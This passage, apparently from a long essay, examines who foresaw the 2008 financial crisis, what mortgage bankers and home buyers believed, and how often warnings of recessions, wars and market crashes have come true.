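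Many prominent economists agreed. Paul Volcker, Greenspan's predecessor at the Fed, wrote in April 2005 that a financial crisis was more likely than wise policy to correct the imbalance. Early that year Nouriel Roubini of New York University, now widely remembered for predicting the housing crash, argued with Brad Setser that foreign central banks might soon stop buying dollars, perhaps causing a hard landing in 2005 or 2006.

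In 2008, investors instead bought dollars for safety and global interest rates hit new lows, as Wagner (2010) notes in *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis*, one of the evaluation's background papers. Anyone who had sold American government bonds to prepare for a dollar crisis would have missed a large gain.

Economists who feared for the dollar still deserve some credit for finding one cause of the boom, the foreign money that helped to keep interest rates low and push up the price of houses and other assets. But they were wrong about where the system would break, and this led the Fund to give bad advice. It urged the American government to cut its budget deficit, although its own analysts showed in 2006 that the trade gap had moved with household saving and hardly at all with the budget. To avoid the crisis it expected, the Fund also wanted American finance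 to keep innovating so that foreign money would keep coming, but this encouraged the products that soon caused a different crisis.

### Rajan at Jackson Hole

Raghuram Rajan, the IMF's chief economist, gave the best account of how finance might fail. He presented it on August 27, 2005, at the Fed's annual conference in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, which that year celebrated Greenspan's career. *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?* (Rajan 2005) began with how bankers were paid. In the 1950s and 1960s they drew largely fixed salaries, faced little competition and knew that depositors might flee if they blundered, so they were very cautious. By 2005 investment managers were handling much of the public's savings. Their pay rose when they beat their rivals and fell much less when they did badly.

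Rajan thought this encouraged managers to take tail risks, which are small chances of very large losses, because investors could not easily see them. Suppose a fund collects 2 percent a year for insuring others against an event that has a 4 percent chance of happening each year and would cost the fund 60 percent of its money. On average it would pay out 2.4 percent a year, more than it collects. But the chance that nothing happens for five years is about 82 percent, so about four in five such managers would look skilled and collect bonuses for all five years.

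Managers also had reason to copy each other, because losing money looks less bad when everyone else loses it too. Low interest rates made both habits worse by sending investors in search of higher returns. Rajan doubted that banks would be able to contain the damage. They had sold many of their simpler loans but usually kept the portion that would take the first losses, and they needed markets to keep working to hedge their more complicated risks. In a crisis, other lenders might therefore distrust the banks just when everyone needed cash from them. He concluded that there was a greater, though still small, probability of a "catastrophic meltdown". He suggested requiring managers to invest some of their own money in the funds they ran.

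Donald Kohn, a Fed governor, replied the same morning in *Comments on Raghuram G. Rajan's Paper* (Kohn, 2005). He thought that risks to individual investors might have grown, but that risks to the whole system probably had not. He cited the Great Moderation, and the years 2001 to 2003, when share prices fell sharply and more companies defaulted but lending held up. Option prices, which depend on how much markets are likely to move, implied that investors expected calm. He pointed out that Japan, which had suffered the worst financial trouble of any industrial country in the previous fifteen years, still relied on the old-fashioned banks that Rajan thought safer. He also expected employers to restrain reckless managers, because a firm that planned to stay in business had a reputation to protect.

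Kohn's evidence was relevant and his point about Japan was good, but the slump of 2001 to 2003 had tested the system mainly with losses on shares and company debt. In 2007 the losses were on mortgages, and they fell on banks and linked funds that had borrowed heavily. Kohn also thought central banks could cushion the newer kind of crisis by lowering interest rates, but the crisis got worse even as the Fed cut its rate from 5.25 to 2 percent between September 2007 and April 2008. To his credit, he acknowledged that people might think the economy more stable than it was.

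Other listeners were ruder. According to The Week's *How an Indian predicted at Jackson Hole a future danger the world* (2026), Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary, is said to have called the warning misguided or Luddite. Rajan's employer put the speech on its website and otherwise ignored it. Staff later told the evaluators that they had thought the danger improbable, and some said colleagues had resented Rajan's taking the lead on finance. Most of them had understood him, since he had also called the chance small, but they thought a small chance of catastrophe could be ignored, while he had argued for taking precautions.

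### Warnings from Basel

The Bank for International Settlements in Basel, which serves the world's central banks, had worried about booms for longer. In 2003 its chief economist, William White, and his colleague Claudio Borio argued that low inflation did not guarantee financial stability. If people believed that central banks had inflation under control, they might lend and borrow more freely, pushing up credit and asset prices too far while consumer prices stayed stable. White and Borio wanted central banks to raise interest rates against such a build-up even when inflation was low. Most central bankers disagreed, usually because they thought nobody could identify a bubble reliably, so it was better to deal with the damage after one burst.

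In a 2004 paper that Bezemer quotes, Borio also questioned whether being able to sell their loans made banks safer. He thought the growth of the markets for these loans might even make funding crises more likely, which is close to what happened in August 2007, when the buyers disappeared. In June 2007 the bank's annual report noted that almost nobody had foreseen the Great Depression or the Asian crises of the 1990s, and that each had followed years of growth so good that people talked of a new era.

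White and Borio explained why calm might be dangerous, but they did not say when it would end. A central banker who took their advice in 2003 would have raised interest rates during a weak recovery to guard against a danger that took four more years to appear. In interviews with the IMF's evaluators, national officials often named White and Roubini as the outsiders who had expressed grave concerns, and admitted that few people had listened.

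### Shiller and Roubini on house prices

Robert Shiller of Yale published *Irrational Exuberance*, a book about overpriced shares, just as the internet boom ended in March 2000. For the second edition, in 2005, he compiled American house prices back to 1890. After inflation, they had changed little over most of the century, then soared from the late 1990s. He warned that further rises in share and house prices could lead to larger falls and possibly a worldwide recession, though he said this was "not inevitable". In August 2006 he and Karl Case wrote of a "significant risk of a very bad period", with foreclosures, serious trouble in financial markets and perhaps a recession sooner than most people expected.

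By then, Case and Shiller noted, almost every American news magazine had put the housing bubble on its cover. IMF economists also worried about house prices. They considered how a fall would affect consumer spending, but thought lenders would be safe because few borrowers had defaulted in the past. That record came from decades when lenders were stricter and average prices seldom fell nationwide. Shiller's warning stood out because he connected falling house prices with defaults and trouble in finance.

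Roubini was more specific. In the summer of 2005 he predicted that house prices would fall by at least 30 percent after inflation over the next three years. They rose for another year, and fell that far only after his three years had passed. In August 2006 he wrote that the housing slump was enough to cause a recession, and called the troubles of subprime lenders a possible "canary in the mine". By November he was describing how the slump would spread from housing to construction, then car makers and other manufacturers, and finally shops. He expected the recession in 2007, and it began that December.

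Roubini's early warnings were largely about households cutting their spending as their houses lost value, which could have caused a recession without any large bank failing. In February 2008 he first set out, in twelve steps, how losses might spread until one or two big investment banks failed. Bear Stearns had to be rescued in March. Credit markets had already been in trouble for six months by February, so this forecast was easier to make, but the IMF's managers were still saying that summer that the danger had passed.

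The table scores each warning by what its author said before August 2007.

| Who | Event | Timing | Mechanism | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rajan | Partly right: a possible meltdown, with a small probability | None given | Mostly right, though he did not say which loans would fail | Right, if the danger came |
| White and Borio | Right: credit booms can end in crises even when inflation is low | None given | Mostly right | No estimate, though they had the Depression in mind |
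| Shiller | Right: falling house prices and a possible recession | Vague in 2005, good in 2006 | Right in outline | Partly right: "a very bad period" |
| Roubini | Right on housing and recession, wrong on the dollar | Early by a year or so | Right on housing, incomplete on banks | Close on house prices |
| The IMF, on the dollar | Wrong about the currency | None given | Mostly wrong | Right that a global recession was possible |

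The people who best understood how banks would fail did not say when it would happen, and the warnings that gave dates were mostly about housing. To foresee the crisis, a regulator in 2006 would have had to combine Roubini's timing with Rajan's explanation of how banks would fail. That regulator had no better way of knowing which predictions to trust than the Tsar had when reading Durnovo's warning in 1914.

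### Bezemer's twelve

In November 2008 Queen Elizabeth asked economists at the London School of Economics why nobody had noticed the crisis coming. Officials in several countries were saying that nobody could have. Dirk Bezemer, a Dutch economist, set out to show that some people had foreseen it, and to find out what they had in common.

He knew that among thousands of commentators some will predict any event by luck, so he applied four tests. Each person had to have explained their reasoning, linked the fall in property prices to a recession, made the prediction publicly, and given some timing for it. Twelve people passed, among them Shiller, Roubini, the economists Dean Baker and Wynne Godley, and a graduate student in Copenhagen. Rajan and Borio failed because they gave no date. John Talbott, a former banker who had written two books predicting a housing crash, failed because he had not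 analysed its wider effects.

Bezemer reasoned that lucky guessers would have little theory in common, whereas the twelve people he studied shared an interest in debt. They distinguished wealth that came from rising prices from wealth that came from building things, and they tracked the borrowing behind it. Godley used a formal model in which one group's spending is another's income and every loan is also somebody's debt. If households spend more than they earn, their debts must grow, and when they stop borrowing, somebody's income falls. The models that central banks preferred left out most of this. In a shorter article, the Levy Institute's *Why some economists could see the crisis coming*, Bezemer argued that it was dangerous for policymakers to ignore balance sheets.

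Bezemer was probably right that the standard models neglected debt, and the IMF's evaluators reached a similar conclusion. But his list of twelve people who foresaw the crisis is much weaker evidence that alternative models can predict crises. He started with people who had been right and then looked for what they shared, so he left out anyone who worried about debt in the same way and predicted a crash that never came. The twelve also had less in common than he suggests. Fred Harrison, a British writer who correctly expected the property market to turn in late 2007 or early 2008, relied on an 18-year cycle in land prices. Two others belonged to the Austrian school, which puts saving and production at the centre of economics and has little use for models like Godley's.

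Some of the twelve passed the timing test easily. Kurt Richebächer, a newsletter writer, predicted in 2001 that the housing bubble would burst "in the foreseeable future". Baker had been calling housing a bubble since 2002 and sold his Washington apartment in May 2004, about eighteen months before prices in the neighbourhood peaked. In late 2006 he forecast that output would shrink by 0.7 percent in 2007, but it grew by about 2 percent. Godley argued from 2000 that growth built on household debt could not last. In April 2007 he expected growth to slow almost to zero and then recover towards 3 percent in 2009 and 2010, but the downturn was far worse.

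Most of the officials' excuses were about severity. Nout Wellink, head of the Dutch central bank, said that nobody had foreseen "the volume of the current avalanche". Bezemer quotes this as an example of the error he wants to correct, but his list does little to refute Wellink's claim. Of the people on the list, Jakob Madsen came closest on severity. In 2003 he predicted the worst recession since the Second World War, but he was writing about Denmark and was four years early.

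Even a correct forecast did not always help the people who acted on it. Peter Schiff, a stockbroker on the list, foresaw the American crisis, but he also expected the dollar to fall and put his clients' money into foreign shares. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in January 2009 that many of those clients had lost heavily.

Bezemer finished his paper in June 2009, before some of the results were known. He counted the Australian economist Steve Keen as a success partly because of a forecast by the Reserve Bank of Australia. The bank expected the country's output to shrink by 1 percent that year, but it grew. Keen also lost a bet that Australian house prices would crash, and in April 2010 he walked more than 200 kilometres from Canberra to the country's highest mountain as the forfeit.

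## Did the people who traded mortgages know the risk?

The bankers who packaged American mortgages into securities in 2005 and 2006 knew far more about the loans than Rajan, Roubini or the IMF did. Economists disagree about whether these bankers knew the loans would fail and carried on for the fees, or believed that house prices would keep rising. If they knew, the best warning of the crisis was in the banks' own files, which a regulator could have demanded. But if they believed prices would keep rising, they would have sincerely reassured any regulator who asked.

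In *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?*, Foote, Gerardi and Willen (2012) blame the losses on a belief, shared by borrowers, bankers and investors, that house prices would rise. They reject most of the more popular account, in which a broker talks a borrower into a loan he can't afford, a banker hides the loan in a complicated security, and the investor who buys it loses his money while the broker and banker keep their fees.

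### What the banks' analysts wrote

Mortgage losses depend on how far house prices fall and how many borrowers default when prices fall. Investors surprised by their losses must have misjudged at least one of these. To find out which, *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis* (Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues, 2008) examines reports that analysts at five large banks wrote between 2004 and 2006. In August 2005, analysts at Lehman Brothers published five scenarios for a pool of new subprime loans and gave each a probability.

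| Scenario | House prices | Probability | Predicted loss on the loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | Up 11 percent a year | 15 percent | 1 to 6 percent |
| Modestly aggressive | Up 8 percent a year | 15 percent | 1 to 6 percent |
| Base | Growth slows to 5 percent a year | 50 percent | 1 to 6 percent |
| Pessimistic | Flat for three years, then up 5 percent a year | 15 percent | 11.1 percent |
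| Meltdown | Down 5 percent a year for three years, then up 5 percent a year | 5 percent | 17.1 percent |

Over the next three years house prices fell slightly faster than in the meltdown scenario, and by 2012 analysts expected these subprime loans to lose about 22 percent. Three years before their bank failed, Lehman's analysts had worked out roughly how much subprime investors would lose, but they gave that outcome a one-in-twenty chance and did not discuss what it would mean.

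One outcome cannot show that the 5 percent probability was too low, but the analysts' other probabilities suggest they were too optimistic. They gave growth of 8 percent or more a 30 percent chance, and flat or falling prices a 20 percent chance. Even their base scenario was optimistic by the standard of Shiller's long record, in which prices had beaten inflation by less than 1 percent a year.

Analysts could test their loss estimates against experience, because house prices had grown at very different rates in different cities. In April 2006 one bank compared Greeley, Colorado, where prices had risen 6 percent since the loans began and 20 percent of borrowers were behind on their payments, with Bakersfield, California, where prices had risen 88 percent and only 2 percent were behind. Extending that pattern to a 20 percent fall in prices gives a delinquency rate of 35 percent, and the actual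 rate was 39 percent.

They had no such test for the chance of a national fall in house prices. One bank's analysts called the risk "remote" in December 2005 because prices had not fallen in any year since at least 1972. Analysts at another bank had already objected that prices had fallen after adjusting for inflation. Such doubts made little difference. In September 2007, more than a year after prices had peaked, one bank headed its update "Near the bottom", and its November update began with "UGLY!"

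Gerardi and colleagues also checked whether the information available at the time could have predicted the losses. Using Massachusetts records from 2000 to 2004, when house prices did not fall, they estimated how the owner's share of a home's value affected the chance of foreclosure. They then applied this estimate to the house prices that followed. It predicted about 85 percent of the foreclosures on homes bought with subprime loans in 2004, and 63 percent for 2005. Records going back to 1990 gave less accurate predictions, although they included a slump, so an analyst's forecast would have depended a good deal on the choice of data.

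Standard & Poor's, which rated mortgage securities for investors, also got the losses wrong. In September 2005 it tested a scenario in which house prices fell 30 percent in two years for half the loans and 10 percent for the rest, and predicted a loss of 5.8 percent and no harm to any security it had rated as fairly safe. Analysts at one bank put the loss in the same scenario at more than twice that. They remained keen on subprime securities because they didn't expect the scenario to happen.

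The economist Deborah Lucas, in a comment printed with the paper, doubted that the analysts' probabilities showed what anyone believed. She argued that banks published research partly to sell securities, so predicting a crash would have meant telling clients not to buy. She thought many investors had understood the danger and taken it deliberately. This is a serious objection to relying on the one-in-twenty figure, and more analysts' reports would not resolve it. Evidence of what bankers did with their own money is more useful.

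### The bankers' own houses

A bonus might lead a banker to sell bad securities, but it gives him no reason to overpay for his own house. In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) therefore used home purchases and sales to test what people in the business believed. They drew 400 mid-level managers, such as traders and vice presidents, from the registration list for the securitisation industry's main conference in early 2006, and used public records to trace the homes each bought and sold between 2000 and 2010. For comparison, they did the same for 400 analysts of company shares, who worked at similar firms and also earned bonuses, and for 400 lawyers who did not specialise in property.

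If the managers had expected a crash, they should have sold homes between 2004 and 2006, or at least avoided buying more. They sold no more often than the share analysts or lawyers. In 2005, for every 100 homeowners in each group, the managers bought about 12 second or more expensive homes, the share analysts 7 and the lawyers 8. The gap between managers and share analysts was wider in Southern California, where the boom was bigger, than around New York.

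Their trading also left them worse off. By the end of 2010 the managers' portfolios had earned about 4 percentage points less than if they had kept the homes they owned in 2000. The share analysts had earned about 2 points less by the same measure. Managers who worked on the selling side of the business did worse than those who bought securities for investors, and managers at the firms whose shares later fell furthest did worse than those at the firms that came through best. If anyone was hiding knowledge of the risk, it would most likely have been the managers on the selling side and those at the worst-hit firms.

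The study can't rule out that the managers bet against housing in ways that property records don't show, though that was difficult for individuals. They were not subprime borrowers, so a manager might have thought the loans he traded were dreadful but his own neighbourhood was safe. Someone who saw a one-in-five chance of a crash might also have bought a house he wanted. So the study is strong evidence that these managers didn't know a crash was coming, but weaker evidence that they saw no danger. A preliminary draft of *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2012) also reported that property lawyers had done better with their own homes than the managers had. If that result is sound, some people close to the housing market did judge it better.

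### What home buyers expected

The public was optimistic too, but mainly about the distant future. Every spring from 2003, Case and Shiller surveyed recent home buyers in four counties in California, Massachusetts and Wisconsin. *What Have They Been Thinking?* (Case, Shiller and Thompson, 2012) found that buyers knew whether local prices were rising and were cautious about the year ahead. In 2003, buyers in Orange County, California, expected prices to rise 9.4 percent over the next year, but they rose 31 percent.

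Their ten-year expectations were much higher. In 2004 the Orange County buyers expected prices to rise 17.4 percent a year for ten years, enough to make a house worth nearly five times as much. Eight years later prices there were 17 percent lower than in 2004. In all four counties the average expectation in 2004 was more than 10 percent a year, roughly the average annual rise in ten big cities over the decade to 2006. Buyers who could put down a tenth of the price and borrow the rest at about 6 percent would have expected to gain more than half their deposit every year.

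These figures overstate the general public's optimism, since people who expected prices to fall were less likely to buy, and under a quarter of buyers replied in 2004. But they show that people without bankers' bonuses could also be extremely optimistic. A decade later, *What Have They Been Thinking?* (Shiller and Thompson, 2022) again found buyers cautious about the short run during another period of rapidly rising prices.

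Buyers also became less optimistic about the long term before prices had dropped much anywhere. Across the four counties, their ten-year expectation for house prices fell by 4 percentage points between 2004 and 2006. In 2004 many buyers attributed rising prices to a shortage of land and houses, but in 2006 the most common explanation for recent price changes was rising interest rates. Managers in the securitisation business bought second and bigger homes at their fastest rate in 2005, when the public's expectations were already falling.

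### Who lost and who won

Foote and colleagues point out that bankers suffered more than outsiders, the opposite of what we would expect if bankers had been fooling them. By June 2008, six of the ten institutions with the largest subprime losses owned companies that had made subprime loans. Bear Stearns executives had put their own money into two of the firm's funds that invested heavily in subprime securities and collapsed in 2007.

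Banks built mortgage securities by dividing the payments from a pool of mortgages into layers. The bottom layers took the first losses, and the top layer, rated AAA, lost money only after the others were gone. The AAA layers held up surprisingly well, and fewer than a tenth of the AAA mortgage securities issued by private firms in 2006 lost money. But banks also gathered about a hundred lower layers from different pools and divided them again to make collateralised debt obligations. When house prices fell everywhere, the lower layers failed together, and about nine-tenths of the AAA parts of these products lost money. Banks had often kept these supposedly safest parts for themselves, which helps explain why they lost so much.

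The biggest winners came from outside the mortgage business. John Paulson, a hedge fund manager who specialised in company mergers, made about $15 billion by betting against subprime securities. He and his colleague Paolo Pellegrini relied on a simple calculation. After inflation, house prices had risen 1.4 percent a year from 1975 to 2000 and more than 7 percent a year over the next five years, so they would have to fall by almost 40 percent to return to the old trend. Michael Burry, a doctor who became an investor, made nearly $1 billion after reading the legal documents to find the worst pools of loans.

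Foote and colleagues take this as evidence that opinions about house prices mattered more than inside knowledge. That seems right about Paulson, but his success also shows that anyone could have done the calculation, which makes it harder to excuse the insiders who didn't. Bank employees also didn't bear all of their firms' losses. A trader who earned large bonuses in 2004 and 2005 kept most of that money when his firm lost billions in 2008.

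### The evidence for bad incentives

Foote and colleagues are also right that investors received a lot of information, including a code for each loan that showed whether the lender had checked the borrower's income. But some of the information was false. *Asset Quality Misrepresentation by Financial Intermediaries* (Piskorski, Seru and Witkin, 2013) compared the details given to investors with credit records. For about one loan in ten, those details misstated whether the buyer would live in the house or left out a second loan on it.

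Being able to sell loans may also have made lenders careless. *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2010) examined loans made with little proof of income. Lenders could sell these loans more easily if the borrower's credit score was at least 620. Borrowers just above that line should have been slightly safer than those just below it, but they defaulted 10 to 25 percent more often, apparently because lenders had checked them less carefully. Other economists dispute whether selling the loans was the reason.

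Some people in the business clearly knew that particular securities were bad. Cheng and colleagues note that lawsuits after the crisis uncovered emails in which people who helped create the securities called them garbage. American regulators accused Goldman Sachs of not telling investors that Paulson, who was betting against one of its products, had helped choose what went into it. Goldman paid $550 million to settle the case in 2010.

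The evidence on executives' pay is mixed. Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann calculated in *The Wages of Failure* (2010) that the top five executives at Bear Stearns took about $1.4 billion in cash bonuses and share sales between 2000 and 2008, and those at Lehman about $1 billion, so they did not lose everything when their firms failed. But Fahlenbrach and Stulz found in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (2011) that bank chief executives generally did not sell shares ahead of the crisis and lost heavily on those they kept. They would have sold if they had known what was coming.

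Pay can affect judgement without any deceit, much as Rajan argued in 2005. A banker who put the chance of a crash at 5 percent, and would keep his bonus either way, had little reason to check whether it was really 25 percent. Doubters inside the banks also found it hard to change what their firms did. According to *The 2007-08 Subprime Mortgage Meltdown, Personally*, a recollection on stories.finance by a former researcher at the Swiss bank UBS, his colleague Tom Zimmerman warned about mortgage quality from 2005 and in February 2007 named six subprime bonds he expected to default. UBS still lost tens of billions of dollars.

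### What market prices showed

From 2006, investors could trade an index based on the cost of insuring subprime mortgage securities against default. The buyer of this insurance paid a regular premium, and the seller covered the losses if borrowers stopped paying. If many well-informed people had expected a crash, they would have bought insurance and pushed up its price.

Gerardi and colleagues report that the cost of insuring lower-rated subprime securities did not change during 2006, although house prices had begun to fall by the autumn. It began to rise in the first quarter of 2007. The AAA layers first showed signs of trouble in August 2007, with the wider crisis. Paulson was buying billions of dollars of insurance on the lower-rated securities in 2006, so other investors must have been willing to sell it to him at the old price.

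Bank shares provided no earlier warning. Bear Stearns shares reached a record of about $170 in January 2007, and Lehman's rose above $85 soon afterwards. In March 2008 JPMorgan agreed to buy Bear Stearns for $10 a share. By comparison, lenders to American share buyers began charging more for the risk nearly two years before the 1929 crash.

The extra yield on risky company bonds had fallen to less than half its historical average by 2004 and stayed low until the middle of 2007. Lucas took this as a sign that investors were unusually willing to take risks, but it could equally mean that they expected few defaults. As with government bonds before 1914, we can't tell which from the yield alone.

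### Which explanation fits whom

Mistaken belief best explains the behaviour of home buyers and of mid-level managers in the securitisation business. Bad incentives best explain why some people falsified loan details or knowingly sold bad assets, though many of them may have expected rising prices to rescue the borrowers. The evidence points to both explanations for senior executives, who were paid to take risks but mostly kept their shares. Standard & Poor's was paid by the firms whose securities it rated, which may have made a low estimate of losses more welcome, but this evidence doesn't prove that it knew the estimate was wrong.

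Neither explanation quite fits the banks' analysts. They forecast well what would happen if house prices fell, but they gave too low a probability to a fall. The title of a Bet On It blog post on the Lehman scenarios, *Conditional Insight, Unconditional Disaster*, describes this combination well. Suppose that losses in Lehman's three favourable scenarios averaged 4 percent. The expected loss across all five scenarios was then about 5.7 percent. Correcting the loss in the meltdown scenario from 17.1 to 22 percent raises the expected loss to only 6 percent. Leaving that loss at 17.1 percent but raising the probability of a meltdown from 5 to 40 percent, and shrinking the other probabilities in proportion, raises the expected loss to about 10 percent.

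An investor who relied on the average would therefore have gained very little from better estimates of the damage. A regulator could have used the same report to work out how much the banks would lose if house prices fell 5 percent a year, then made them hold enough capital to survive that loss, without having to decide whether the analysts were right about the odds.

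## How often do warnings and booms end in nothing?

Holding extra capital costs a bank money, so a regulator who acted on every warning would impose that cost for many warnings that came to nothing. Whether that is worthwhile depends partly on the base rate, which is how often an event happens across all comparable cases. If economies shrink in about one year in eight, a forecaster who knows nothing else about next year should put the risk at about one in eight. A warning may justify raising that figure, but the forecaster can't tell by how much without knowing how often such warnings have been right.

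Past cases fall into four groups, depending on whether someone gave a warning and whether a catastrophe followed.

| | Catastrophe followed | No catastrophe followed |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Durnovo on war, February 1914; Warburg on shares, March 1929 | *The Times* on war over Serbia's port, 1912; Babson on shares, 1926 |
| No warning | Brailsford on peace, 1914; Fisher on shares, 1929 | Most ordinary years |

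Anyone who studies only 1914, 1929 and 2008 sees almost no cases where disaster didn't happen. Studying disasters is enough to work out what share of them somebody foresaw. But to work out what share of warnings came true, we also have to count the warnings that came to nothing, including the ones nobody remembers. Likewise, to judge how dangerous a calm period is, we have to count both the calm periods that ended in disaster and those that didn't.

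### Recessions

Recessions are far more common than catastrophes, and economists have counted how often they did and didn't happen, both when forecasters predicted one and when they didn't. In *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, An, Jalles and Loungani (2018) collected forecasts for 63 countries between 1992 and 2014. They counted any year in which a country's output fell as a recession, and compared the outcome with private economists' average forecast from April of the year before.

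| | Output fell | Output did not fall |
|---|---|---|
| Economists forecast a fall | 5 | 8 |
| Economists forecast growth | 148 | 1,145 |

Economists foresaw 5 of the 153 recessions. They predicted a recession only 13 times, but those warnings were worth heeding, because 38 percent came true, compared with a base rate of 11.7 percent. Their predictions of growth gave almost no reassurance, because a recession followed 11.4 percent of them.

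Someone who predicted growth every time would have been right in 1,153 of 1,306 cases, while the professional economists were right in 1,150. Counting correct answers is a poor way to judge forecasts of rare events, because a forecaster who never gives a warning scores so well. The table is also a little unfair to the economists, because a single central forecast leaves out any smaller chance of a recession that they saw.

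Their forecasts improved as the recession got closer. They had predicted 14 of the 153 recessions by October of the year before, and 84 by April of the recession year. False alarms, meaning warnings of recessions that did not come in the stated time, rose from 8 to 27 over the twelve months to that April, though many of these were forecasts of a slight fall in a year of slight growth. Forecasters were slowest to recognise how large the fall would be. In January 2008 the average forecast was that American output would grow by about 3 percent in 2009, but it shrank by about 3 percent.

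The IMF's own forecasts were almost identical. In April of the year before each recession, it missed 147 of the 153. The IMF's evaluators blamed groupthink and pressure to conform for its failure before 2008, but private forecasters, who did not answer to the IMF's member governments, did just as badly. They may have copied the IMF or each other. In a wider count reported by BNN Bloomberg (2019), the IMF was projecting fewer than a quarter of downturns even by the spring of the year they happened.

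An and colleagues also looked at booms, to see whether forecasters were just reluctant to give bad news. Forecasters missed booms too: in December of a boom year, the average forecast for that same year was still about 1.5 percentage points too low. This suggests that forecasters have trouble predicting any large departure from normal. An and colleagues take it as some support for the view that forecasters erred more from a lack of information than from reluctance to give bad news.

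### Wars

Ferguson studied a few great wars, while the political scientist Thomas Chadefaux studied all wars between and within states from 1816 to 2007. His paper, *Market anticipations of conflict onsets* (2017), uses government bond yields to estimate how likely investors thought each war was. Investors tended to underestimate the risk before a war and to react with surprise as soon as it began, and they did not improve over the period. If that is right, the calm in London in June 1914 was not unusual.

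A war can surprise investors who judged its likelihood correctly, though. Suppose a war would cut the price of a bond from 100 to 90, and investors correctly put the chance of war at one in five. The bond will trade at about 98, then fall by 8 if war breaks out or rise by 2 if the danger passes. Over ten such crises with two wars, the two falls of 8 and the eight rises of 2 cancel out. But a researcher who looks only at the two wars will see prices drop sharply both times.

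Rexer, Kapstein and Rivera (2023), in *Pricing Conflict Risk*, raise this objection to Chadefaux and try to overcome it. They studied 313 outbreaks of fighting in 44 countries between 2004 and 2020, comparing the daily prices of those countries' bonds with those of countries that had no outbreak in the period. Neither fights between rival armed groups, such as Mexican drug cartels, nor attacks on civilians moved prices. When a government's own forces were fighting, bond prices fell about 1.2% within fifteen days.

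They then worked out how far prices should have fallen. In their model, a country has a 14 percent chance of being in conflict in any year, a conflict costs it 5.8 percent of its income a year, and one year of fighting makes another likely. Investors who knew this and were certain a conflict had started should have marked the bond down by 1.55. Actual investors marked it down by 14 percent of that amount on the first day, 54 percent by the fifth and 76 percent by the fifteenth. So they reacted too slowly for about two weeks, and then their price was roughly right. The remaining shortfall could mean they thought a conflict costs about 4.4 percent of income a year rather than 5.8. The estimates are also imprecise enough that this shortfall may not be real.

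Investors also reacted most where they had the least reason to expect conflict. The average fall was about 1.5 in countries with no conflict in the previous ten years, and close to zero in countries with conflict in all ten.

Rexer and colleagues make a good case that a price drop alone doesn't prove investors misjudged the odds, and their point applies to July 1914. But their argument is weaker as a defence of investors facing a general war, because the sample consists mainly of middle-income countries, and fewer than a third of its conflicts involved a government's own forces. The sample also omits many of the most fragile countries, which can't borrow on world markets, and includes nothing like a war among the great powers.

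Other work finds that investors did respond before the fighting began. In *Wars, threats, and the sovereign bond market*, Federle, Greenwood and colleagues (2026) compiled more than 300,000 monthly bond prices going back to 1822. They found that military threats lowered the bond prices of the threatened country but not those of the country making the threat. July 1914 was an exception, since Austrian bonds fell while Austria was preparing to threaten Serbia. For the Second World War, *Using Markets to Measure Pre-War Threat Assessments* (2006) examined bond yields in the Nordic countries, where historians had long maintained that hardly anyone noticed the growing danger. It found that investors there saw the risk of war rise significantly around the main events.

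Newspapers may have given a better warning than prices. In *Early warning signals for war in the news*, Chadefaux (2014) built a weekly index of tension from a century of newspaper articles and compared it with every war since 1900. Reports of conflict increased sharply before wars began, and tension rose more than a year before wars between states and six months before civil wars. Using only what was in print at the time, he could predict the start of a war within the next few months with up to 85 percent confidence. If newspapers contained that much information and bond prices did not, investors must have given too little weight to what they read.

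Bondholders may have had reason to ignore tension in the newspapers, because wars are rare. Suppose a given country has a 1 percent chance of a war starting in any year, and newspapers report rising tension before 85 percent of wars but also in 15 percent of peaceful years. (These are not Chadefaux's figures.) Over 10,000 such years, newspapers would report rising tension before 85 of the 100 wars, and also in 1,485 years when no war starts. A reader who expected war each time would be right about once in eighteen. Tension would still raise the risk of war from 1 percent to more than 5 percent. A government should take that increase seriously, though a bondholder might reasonably ignore it.

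### Stock market booms

*Bubble Investing* (Goetzmann 2015) provides the nearest thing to a base rate for booms. It uses yearly returns from about forty stock markets between 1900 and 2014, including some that war or revolution had shut. In 72 cases, a market doubled in a single year. Three of those markets lost half their value or more the following year (Austria in 1924, Argentina in 1977 and Poland in 1994), while six doubled again.

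Few booms end within a year, so he also looked further ahead. Of the markets that had doubled in one year, 15 percent stood at less than half their peak-year value five years later, and 27 percent had at least doubled again. He then widened the definition of a boom to include markets that had doubled over three years, as the American market had by 1928 and again by 1999. Of these 460 markets, about 10 percent had halved five years later, compared with 6 percent of all markets in all years. He concludes that a boom raises the chance of a crash only slightly, and that investors who sell out of fear miss substantial gains. His oldest example is the Casa di San Giorgio, a Genoese bank whose shares doubled in 1602. Anyone who sold in 1603 would have missed a twenty-year boom and waited eighty years for the price to come back down.

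That conclusion suits an investor better than it suits a regulator. An investor can weigh the extra risk of halving against the larger chance of doubling. A regulator worried about bank failures gets little benefit from the doublings. For the regulator, a rise in the risk from 6 to 10 percent means two-thirds more crashes, and a rise from 6 to 15 percent means more than twice as many.

Booms also happen outside the stock market. Goetzmann lists six three-year periods in which the American market doubled, ending in 1928, 1935, 1945, 1956, 1997 and 1999. The boom before 2008 was in houses and mortgage debt, so someone applying his rule in 2007 would have seen no boom. A fall in share prices also doesn't have to bring down anything else. Of the six booms, only the one in the 1920s led to a collapse of the banks.

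A longer American record shows that the evidence is thin. *Bubbles, Booms and Crashes in the US Stock Market 1792-2024* (Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler, 2026) uses monthly prices, without dividends, to count what happened in the five years after each boom.

| Rise over three years | Episodes | Rose as much again | Lost the whole gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent or more | 394 | 144 | 50 |
| 75 percent or more | 158 | 30 | 29 |
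| 100 percent or more | 65 | 7 | 10 |

Goetzmann and colleagues write that further booms outnumbered reversals at every size of boom. In their counts, this is true for the smaller booms, but the two are equal at 75 percent and reversals outnumber further booms at 100 percent. This discrepancy matters little because the episodes overlap. A single event such as the boom of the 1920s appears in every three-year window that touches it, so the 65 largest booms may represent only a handful of separate events. Goetzmann and colleagues warn against calculating precise odds from them.

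They also found that after an industry's shares had doubled within a year, both a crash and another boom became much more likely than usual, while the average return afterwards was close to that of the whole market. It would have been sensible to expect the average outcome while preparing for a much wider range of outcomes than before.

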